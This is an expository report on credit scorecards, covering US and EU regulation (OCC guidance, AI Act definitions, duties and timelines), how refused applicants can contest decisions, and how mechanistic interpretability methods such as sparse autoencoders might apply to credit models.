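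For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This lets a bank defend boosted trees without being able to read them, but the guidance names no method and sets no minimum standard. Explanations of boosted trees can change with the comparison group, so a validator should recompute an interpretability measure under other reasonable settings before relying on it. A validator can read a scorecard's points directly and can use the scorecard as a benchmark for the trees.

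The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, such as a bureau score, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. The bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, and it can compare the scores with its own borrowers' repayments without seeing the formula.

Orrick notes that the new guidance puts less weight than the old on separating validators from developers in the organisation, and no longer discusses the analysis of overrides, which are cases where staff decide against the model. Overrides matter when interpreting a scorecard's default rates. If staff approve 200 people below the cut-off because of savings the scorecard leaves out, and few of them default, the low default rate may reflect the staff's good judgement rather than an error in the points.

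The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The replacement guidance covers models of every kind and is not specific to scoring. Lenders' duties under Regulation B are unaffected.

### The OCC's later framework and its critics

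On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners. The bulletin that introduced it, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), describes it as support for evaluating how banks use "super intelligence" in normal business. According to the framework, which cites an executive order, the term covers the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026).

The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers, but a footnote leaves non-generative and non-agentic models under the April guidance. A bank may need both documents for one application. If an AI agent reads payslips and enters the applicant's income, the November framework is more relevant to the agent, and the April guidance to the scorecard that uses the figure. An examiner would also have to check the income figure the agent passes to the scorecard, because a misread payslip can put an applicant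 in the wrong income bin even when the scorecard works as designed.

The framework suggests classifying uses by their possible consequences, the agency given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The same reasoning applies to scorecards, which are simple but can lead a lender to refuse credit to thousands of people.

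The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework for examiners, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks may do so anyway, because Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that they typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not binding.

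Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group thinks the framework fails to address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

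The objection about unexplained refusals is partly right. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the framework recognises that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and that banks' legal obligations stay the same. But the framework gives examiners no standard for how good an explanation must be. The gap matters at least as much in the April guidance, because that guidance covers most credit scoring models and leaves interpretability measures optional.

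The other two objections concern wording that has practical effects. The framework mentions boards only to say that they *may* set a risk appetite for AI and name the people accountable. Elsewhere the OCC says that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI. The two statements are compatible, but a bank could easily follow whichever one it prefers.

Better Markets had also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already entitles most refused applicants to specific reasons. Independent audits would be the larger change, because the April guidance lets a bank's own staff validate its models.

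More guidance may follow. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on model risk and on banks' use of AI in particular.

### Is a scorecard an AI system under EU law?

The AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but its duties apply only if the scoring system counts as AI. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may also adapt after deployment. Ordinary software can meet most of this definition, so whether a scoring system counts as AI depends mainly on whether it infers how to generate its outputs.

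Under Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, inference includes the ability to derive models or algorithms from data and goes beyond basic data processing. The recital excludes systems based only on rules that people wrote. A scorecard's points come from data, but people set the formula that turns them into a score. Industry representatives told the European Commission they doubted whether logistic regression should count.

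In 2025 the Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimization methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods" because, although these systems can infer, they do not go beyond basic data processing.

Poretschkin and Naeven point out two problems with this paragraph. It contradicts Recital 12, under which any system that can infer goes beyond basic data processing. It is also unclear what it would mean for a scorecard to "accelerate" an optimisation, because fitting a regression is itself an optimisation, as is training most other machine-learning models. Read literally, the paragraph may exempt only tools that speed up established calculations, and may not apply to a bank that uses a fitted regression to score people.

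The drafting history doesn't settle whether a scorecard counts as an AI system. The Commission's 2021 proposal had an annex of AI methods that included general statistical techniques, and critics thought the annex would cover much conventional software. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, replaced the annex with recitals, one of which classed logistic regression as machine learning. The final Act has no such list.

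To put borderline cases in order, Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how far data shape the route from input to output.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: people fix the whole procedure | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | A choice among options listed in advance | Stepwise selection of features |
| 3a | A structure that can be written down | Decision trees, tree-made bins |
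| 3b | A structure based on similarity between cases | Scoring people like their nearest neighbours in the data |
| 4 | The features themselves | Deep neural networks |

A system's level is that of its highest-level step. The hand-built scorecard is at level 1 because people chose the bins and features and used data only to fit the slopes. The automated scorecard is almost equally accurate, but it is at level 3a because a decision tree set the bin boundaries.

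Which levels the Act covers depends on how paragraph 42 is read. If it exempts regression, level 1 falls outside the Act, levels 3 and 4 fall inside, and level 2 is uncertain. On the other reading, fitting slopes to data already counts as deriving a model from data, so both scorecards are AI. Only a court can make a binding choice between these readings.

### Does automated binning change what an auditor needs to know?

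Under the first reading, the method of choosing cut points decides whether a lender has to meet the Act's high-risk duties. Yet for the three counts of late payments, the two scorecards have the same bins and WoEs, and their points differ by at most one. A reader therefore can't tell the risk level from the table alone and has to know how the developers made it.

Small changes in that history can move a scorecard between levels. Poretschkin and Naeven discuss merging bins and overriding the tree, and their rules also cover the other cases below.

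| How the developers made the scorecard | Level |
|---|---|
| Cuts and features chosen by hand | 1 |
| Cuts made by a tree, features selected stepwise | 3a |
| The same, but an expert merges two similar bins | 3a |
| The same, but an expert replaces all the tree's cuts | 2 |
| Exact search for five bins among 20 pre-bins, features chosen by hand | Probably 2 |

The last row follows from a footnote in their paper. If a developer lists the possible cut points in advance and fixes a small number of cuts, the algorithm only chooses from a fixed list. Their example has 99 possible cut points, and they place a search for one or two cuts below level 3. Two cuts allow 4,851 combinations, and merging 20 pre-bins into five bins allows fewer, 3,876. An exact program like Navas-Palencia's could therefore rank lower than a decision tree, even though it searches its options more thoroughly.

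The hand-built scorecard also depends more on the data than "level 1" suggests, because the researchers moved the cuts repeatedly to raise the IV. A person who does this is searching the outcomes for good cut points, as a tree does, and runs the same risk of fitting chance patterns, though the person works more slowly and makes fewer attempts.

An auditor therefore has to ask most of the same questions in both cases. How many goods and bads are in each bin? Did the developers use the test records to choose the cuts? Do the slopes have the right signs, and do the bins remain valid for later loans?

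Automation changes the evidence available to an auditor. With the code and settings, an auditor can rerun a tree on a hundred resamples of the data and see how far the cuts move. Nobody can rerun an analyst's judgement, so for hand-made bins the auditor depends on notes of what the analyst tried and why. But the analyst can explain why a cut is at 5,000, while the only reason for the tree's cut at 3,332.5 is that it reduced entropy. If a lender lets the program redraw the bins regularly without review, the auditor also needs to know which version scored each applicant.

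The levels are also too coarse to show how readable a system is. Decision trees are at level 3a, so by the same logic a model made of hundreds of boosted trees belongs at the same level as a 31-row scorecard that anyone can add up. A low level also doesn't guarantee fair results, since even Alcarva's plain logistic regression put a marginalised subgroup at a disadvantage.

Poretschkin and Naeven set out to interpret the legal definition, not to measure risk, so none of this refutes them. But it is a reason to doubt that the definition, if read to exempt level 1, picks out the scorecards that most need an audit. Under that reading, a bank could also gain the exemption by having someone retype the cut points.

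### Duties for high-risk credit scoring

Annex III of the Act covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those that detect fraud. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scorecard has both sets of duties.

| Duty | Who | What it means for a scorecard |
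|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Provider | Look for foreseeable harm, such as wrongful refusals, and reduce it |
| Use suitable data (Article 10) | Provider | Check the loan records for gaps, errors and bias |
| Document and log (Articles 11 and 12) | Provider | Record how the developers chose bins and slopes, and keep a trace of use |
| Allow understanding and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Provider | Give lending staff instructions, known limits and a way to intervene |
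| Be accurate and robust (Article 15) | Provider | State the accuracy and test it |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Deployer | Identify who could be harmed, and how, before first use |
| Explain decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | Answer an affected person who asks |

A bank that already validates its models will have much of this material, but the fundamental rights assessment requires new work. Outcomes analysis shows whether accepted borrowers repaid, and a bank can do it without checking which groups it refuses most often.

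The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment passed in 2026, eased some of these duties. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), smaller firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and deployers may reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment.

The amended Act also has a new Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. This removes one legal obstacle to testing for ethnic proxies, but a lender that has never recorded ethnicity would still have to ask its borrowers or infer it.

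Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For a scorecard, this could mean telling the applicant that the score led to the refusal, which features lowered the score most and what else the bank considered.

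The right under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Refused applicants for most consumer loans can use the Consumer Credit Directive, and those who face a fully automated decision can use the GDPR. Article 86 is likely to matter most for loans outside the Directive where staff made the final decision with the help of a score. If a hand-built scorecard is not AI, the applicants it scores have no rights under Article 86 but keep their rights under the other two laws, which do not depend on the definition of AI.

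### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of the high-risk rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then.

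The legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national bodies that will oversee compliance were late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

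Banks in the EU welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). But a bank designing a scorecard now may still be using it in December 2027, and there is no agreed standard yet for how accurate the scorecard must be or how to test its data for bias. The easiest precaution is to record every cut point tried, the data behind it and the reason for the final choice. A developer can do this in minutes while building the scorecard, but the record is very hard to reconstruct two years later.

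## How do legal explanations differ from the aims of AI interpretability research?

Suppose a lender replaces its scorecard with a neural network. The network takes as input the usual credit features and the wording, time and amount of every payment in the applicant's bank account over the past year. It estimates one applicant's risk of default at 16 per cent. The lender, whose limit is 10 per cent, refuses the loan and names high utilisation and a recent late payment as the main reasons.

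The applicant, the bank's validator and an interpretability researcher could all ask why the network produced 16 per cent, but they would need different answers.

| | Applicant | Validator | Interpretability researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The applicant and anyone who reviews a complaint | The bank's managers and its supervisor | Developers and other researchers |
| Object explained | One decision | The model's performance over many loans | The computation inside the network |
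| Test of success | The applicant can find a mistake or change the outcome | Predictions match defaults on new loans, and the bank knows where they fail | The account predicts how the network reacts to new inputs and to changes inside it |
| Typical failure | The reasons are true but useless | A good average hides errors for some borrowers | A label fits the examples studied but not others |

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) lists more audiences, including analysts and internal oversight boards, and argues that no single explanation suits them all.

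### Improving the record or disputing the decision

An applicant who is refused credit can accept the decision and improve their record, for instance by paying down a credit card, or argue that the lender made a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call the first response recourse and the second contestability, and note that researchers have mostly worked on recourse.

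They also use two standards for a mistake. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true risk, given the features, is within the lender's limit. If the true risk of default is 16 per cent, 84 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid, but the lender followed its own rules in refusing them.

Freiesleben and colleagues then examined what an applicant can prove about a refusal with popular explanation methods, assuming the applicant's intuitions about lending are sound. One method, the counterfactual explanation, identifies a small change to the record that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the applicant uses 61 per cent of their credit limit and learns that 59 per cent would have meant approval. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the network is wrong about one of them, but the mistake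 could be the approval at 59 per cent. This intuition also cannot hold for every similar pair. Any cut-off separates some similar applicants, and a lender that applied it step by step along the whole range would have to make the same decision for everyone.

Another method, LIME, fits a linear model to the network's predictions for records close to the applicant's. It might show predicted risk falling as the requested loan grows, which most people would consider a fault. If the linear model fits closely enough and larger loans are not in fact less risky, some of the nearby predictions must be wrong. But such an error may not change the decision. If the network predicts a risk of 16 per cent and the true risk is 14, the lender would refuse the loan at either figure.

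The researchers reach a similar result for Anchors, which are sets of conditions under which the network almost always makes the same decision for similar applicants. An anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb can reveal an error in how the network treats those applicants. It adds little for a refused applicant, because someone who met a sufficient condition for approval could contest the refusal on that ground alone.

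A counterfactual can also distract the applicant from an error in their credit record. Suppose the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The advice to cut utilisation to 25 per cent is correct for this network but does not mention the false entry. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation, and proposes letting applicants test a limited number of changes of their own.

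Applicants may also read too much into a counterfactual. Someone told that an account balance of 2,000 would have brought approval will probably expect any higher balance to work too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such natural readings can be wrong for a complex model, which might approve the applicant at 2,000 but refuse them at 3,000. The paper proposes attaching an interpretation to the explanation that is valid for the model in question. A monotone constraint on the balance would make the applicant's expectation correct, provided nothing else in their record changed.

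### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards.

| Evidence | Example | What the lender would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect feature values | The late payment is someone else's | The stored record, and a new prediction from the corrected one |
| Overruling evidence | Savings that the network never saw | A chance to submit it, and someone with the power to weigh it |
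| Predictive multiplicity | Equally good versions of the network disagree | Decisions from a random sample of such versions |

An applicant has the clearest case for challenging a denial when the record contains an error. If the network approves the corrected record, the lender can hardly call the new prediction unreliable, because it relies on the same network for every other applicant.

Predictive multiplicity arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a network starts from. Suppose the lender trains 100 versions by the same procedure, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse. Only one decision can be right given the features, so a randomly chosen version has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person. This is not the chance that the refusal was wrong, because if refusal is correct, the mistaken versions are the 30 that approved.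 The disagreement does show that the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a member of staff to review the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, for overruling evidence, using more information cannot raise the expected number of wrong decisions. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, this is true in general only if mistakes are weighted by their cost. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 5.5 per cent risk on the known features. The lender approves them all and 11 default. New evidence then shows that 100 of them have no risk and the other 100 have a risk of 11 per cent. If the lender refuses the riskier group, it avoids the 11 defaults but turns away 89 people who would have repaid. Mistakes rise from 11 to 89, but the total cost falls because a 10 per cent limit implies that a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good customer.

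A lender may object that training many versions of its model is expensive, that test queries could expose the model, and that reviewing extra documents takes staff time. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this burden could be significant, but reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence. They think the GDPR arguably already grants access to it.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) claims that explanations produced after the fact cannot support genuine contestation because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. This claim is too sweeping, because baseline Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between two applicants' scores. An auditor can therefore check them against the model, although they don't show whether the score was right.

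### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that a lender can satisfy transparency rules on paper with explanations that only its technical staff understand, and calls this a "regulatory fiction". In the studies Górski cites, people who saw the output of methods such as LIME were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. Even a correct general statement can mislead, because a model may give income half of the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case.

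Górski would replace technical explanation with justification. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reached a conclusion from the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give reasons for a verdict, not to describe the brain activity that led to it, and a judge who relied on an expert cannot simply answer that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank that refuses credit should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

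A convincing justification can leave out what drove the score. A clerk could cite a late payment to justify refusing a loan that the network would have approved if some payment descriptions had been worded differently. US law guards against this by requiring lenders to name factors they actually scored. A justification therefore needs to rest on an accurate technical explanation, even if the applicant never reads it.

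*The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an online essay by SmarterArticles, reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues had earlier derived requirements for explanations from fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. They concluded that each field of law needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods fall short especially on correctness and on stating how certain an explanation is.

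The leading reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group, so lenders could already check how certain that reason is by trying several reasonable groups and recording whether it stays the same.

Other researchers start from the law. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts expect under the GDPR, treats comprehensibility as a condition for an explanation to be legally valid and for people to exercise their other rights. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert sorted requirements by features such as who receives the explanation and what it explains. The paper then ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act. A lender could use such a ranking to choose a method that produces the right kind of explanation, but would still have to check whether each explanation is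 accurate.

The law also limits how much technical evidence reaches an applicant. This is partly why Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the EU court's ruling in that case a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions. An applicant may get a clearer explanation but still be unable to have an independent expert test it.

### Whether the model is sound

The validator could accept this refusal without resolving any of these disputes. Suppose the bank had run a trial in which it lent to 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 16 per cent, and 160 defaulted. The network's predictions at that level would then be accurate on average, whatever information it extracts from the payments. The trial would not show whether the late payment on this applicant's file actually happened.

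An accurate average can also hide two opposite errors. If half of the 1,000 had a true risk of 8 per cent and the other half 24 per cent, 160 would still default, but the first 500 were within the lender's limit and should have qualified. The validator can discover this only by splitting the borrowers in the right way, and free-text payments allow endless ways to split them.

An explanation method can suggest which groups a validator should check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes methods that test how sensitive a model is to a concept people have defined, which can reveal a proxy for caste even when the data contain no caste label. The same work warns that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness may show only that someone generated an explanation. The validator still has to compare approvals and defaults in the groups the method identifies.

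### What the network computed

Post-hoc attribution methods such as Shapley values divide a trained model's output among its inputs. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) argues that this kind of feature importance does not reveal the internal mechanisms that produce the decision. Mechanistic interpretability studies those mechanisms, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes its aim as reverse-engineering neural networks.

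*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must identify particular internal variables, show how they combine, predict the model's behaviour on new examples, and be testable by intervention (changing something inside the network and observing the effect).

Suppose a researcher finds a group of units in the lender's network that becomes active when a salary arrives every month and lowers the predicted risk. The units may detect regular income, or they may only detect the word "payroll". If most employers use that word, both explanations fit nearly all past records. To tell them apart, the researcher can change the word and keep the dates and amounts the same. They can also switch the units off to check that the predicted risk rises. If the units detect the word, the researcher can predict that the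 network will misjudge people whose employers describe salaries differently. The validator might have to wait two years for those people's defaults to reveal the error.

Real networks are harder to interpret because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Networks can store more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. With two units, a network could represent three features as the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first unit could mean either of the last two features. The values of both units together distinguish them, as long as the features are rarely active at once.

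A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a second network that receives the first network's internal values, expresses them through a larger set of learned features, and rebuilds the original values from those features. In its simplest form, training minimises

squared error of the rebuilt values + λ × sum of the feature activations

where the activations cannot be negative, and each feature's contribution to the rebuilt values has a fixed length. A larger λ leaves fewer features active for any one record, in the hope that each will stand for one thing.

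Sparse dictionary learning is not guaranteed to find the features a network uses. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* analyses spurious minima, which are solutions where training can stop although better ones exist. Its benchmark packs 1,000 known features into 768 dimensions, but nobody has a list of the true features in a lender's network to compare with the result.

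Interpretability research on tabular data, the kind lenders use, is at an early stage. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) argues that interpretability methods developed for images fail on tabular data. It studied networks that compress and regenerate records, so its result may not apply to a network that predicts default. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* examined models from the family that led the benchmark of 14 loan data sets and is, as far as its researchers know, the first mechanistic study of them. It traced how the answer forms from layer to layer and found structured internal computation. A lender could not yet use these findings to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

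Some bank staff are trying to use mechanistic interpretability to monitor AI. In the Risk.net podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays quantitative analysts discuss their method.

A complete mechanistic explanation would still not answer the applicant's or the validator's questions. An ordinary scorecard's points table, for example, meets all four of the textbook's conditions: it lists every variable, shows how they add up, predicts the score of any new record, and lets anyone test it by changing an entry. Yet SCHUFA's published table did not settle whether its criteria were fair or its points accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise expect that mechanistic methods alone would not enable people to overturn decisions.

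### Weight of evidence for a learned feature

Scorecard bins need features with a name and an order, such as income. A year of payments has to be turned into such features first, for example by calculating total rent or days overdrawn. A network that takes the payments as direct input learns its own features, and a developer can bin their activations because they are numbers.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature, number 412, in the lender's network. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 past borrowers.

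| Activation of feature 412 | Borrowers | Bads | Default rate | WoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 560 | 7% | 0.39 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 1,200 | 240 | 20% | −0.81 |
| Above 1 | 800 | 200 | 25% | −1.10 |

The feature has an IV of 0.36, which is strong on Siddiqi's scale, and risk rises steadily with activation. The table is good evidence that the feature is associated with default.

It does not identify what the feature represents. Suppose a researcher names the feature "gambling" because the payments that activate it most strongly all went to betting firms. The feature might instead respond to any payment made after midnight, which would count against people who work night shifts. Testing it on a grocery order placed at two in the morning would help to distinguish the two readings.

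The table also doesn't show whether the feature affects the score, because WoE is calculated only from the activations and the borrowers' outcomes. If the developers cut every connection leading out of the feature, it could no longer influence any decision, but its WoE would stay the same. Replacing goods and bads with approved and refused applicants would measure the feature's association with the decision instead. But if two features are always active together and only one affects the score, both would have the same WoE. To find the cause, the researcher has to switch off each feature separately and record how the predicted risk changes. Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish evidence about default from contributions to a score.

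The usual binning rules also work poorly for learned features. Sparse autoencoders are trained to produce features that are rarely active. If a feature is active for 1 per cent of borrowers, a minimum bin size of 5 per cent forces the developer to group those borrowers with others for whom it is inactive, which removes most of the information. A monotone constraint is hard to justify until the feature has been reliably interpreted, because the developer has no reason to expect risk to rise or fall with it.

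Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) come close to a scorecard of learned features with *XNNTab*. They train a neural network on tabular data and use a sparse autoencoder to split its internal representation into features meant to have one meaning each. An automated method describes each feature in human terms, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. They report that XNNTab outperforms interpretable models and performs comparably to networks people cannot read.

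The weights in such a sum show how each learned feature affects the output, which a WoE table cannot do. An applicant would still find the model harder to use than a points table, because one entry in the credit record can affect many learned features. For example, paying down a card might lower the predicted risk through one feature and raise it through another.

The researchers' earlier paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), calls its model, XNNTab, fully interpretable, but that depends on the descriptions of its features being right. Suppose a feature is described as "high utilisation and several recent inquiries". The description might fit 90 per cent of the records that activate the feature, yet half of all records that fit the description might not activate it. An applicant who fits the description could not tell whether the feature had counted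 against them. XNNTab also starts from columns that already have names, so it does not resolve the harder case of raw payments.

### What interpretability research could borrow from scorecards

Even where scorecard tables don't help, researchers could borrow scorecard developers' habit of reporting effects on a fixed scale, such as one on which 20 points double the odds of repayment. The activations of a learned feature have no natural unit, because a researcher can multiply them all by ten and divide the outgoing weights by ten without changing the rebuilt values. For a credit model, it would be clearer to report how much the log odds of default change when the researcher switches the feature off. A change of 0.69 would mean the same thing for every feature and every version of the network.

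Careful scorecard developers also record the choices they tried. For a sparse autoencoder, the record would include the layer, the number of features, the value of λ and every name the researcher considered for a feature. The number of features examined matters most. Suppose a researcher sorts 10,000 features into three bins each and keeps those with an IV above 0.02. About one worthless feature would pass by luck in a sample of 9,000 goods and 1,000 bads, but about 4,000 would pass in a sample of 900 goods and 100 bads. A reader who saw only the best twenty features could not tell which sample they came from.

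A sign check would test whether a feature's name is accurate. Before intervening, the researcher would write down whether a feature called "gambling" should raise or lower predicted risk, then vary its activation for many applicants. If the risk falls for some of them when the researcher expected it to rise, the name may be wrong, or the feature may interact with others, as file age did with utilisation. The researcher should investigate both possibilities before anyone uses the name in a notice to an applicant.

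Monitoring is the scorecard practice that applies most directly to learned features. In the table for feature 412, the three bins hold 80, 12 and 8 per cent of borrowers. If they hold 70, 15 and 15 per cent of applicants a year later, the population stability index is 0.064, a moderate change by Sudjianto and Burakov's limits. More people may be gambling, or a payment company may have changed the wording on its transactions. To find out which, the bank would have to read a sample of the payments. It would also have to keep the same network and autoencoder throughout the year, because feature 412 could represent something else after retraining.
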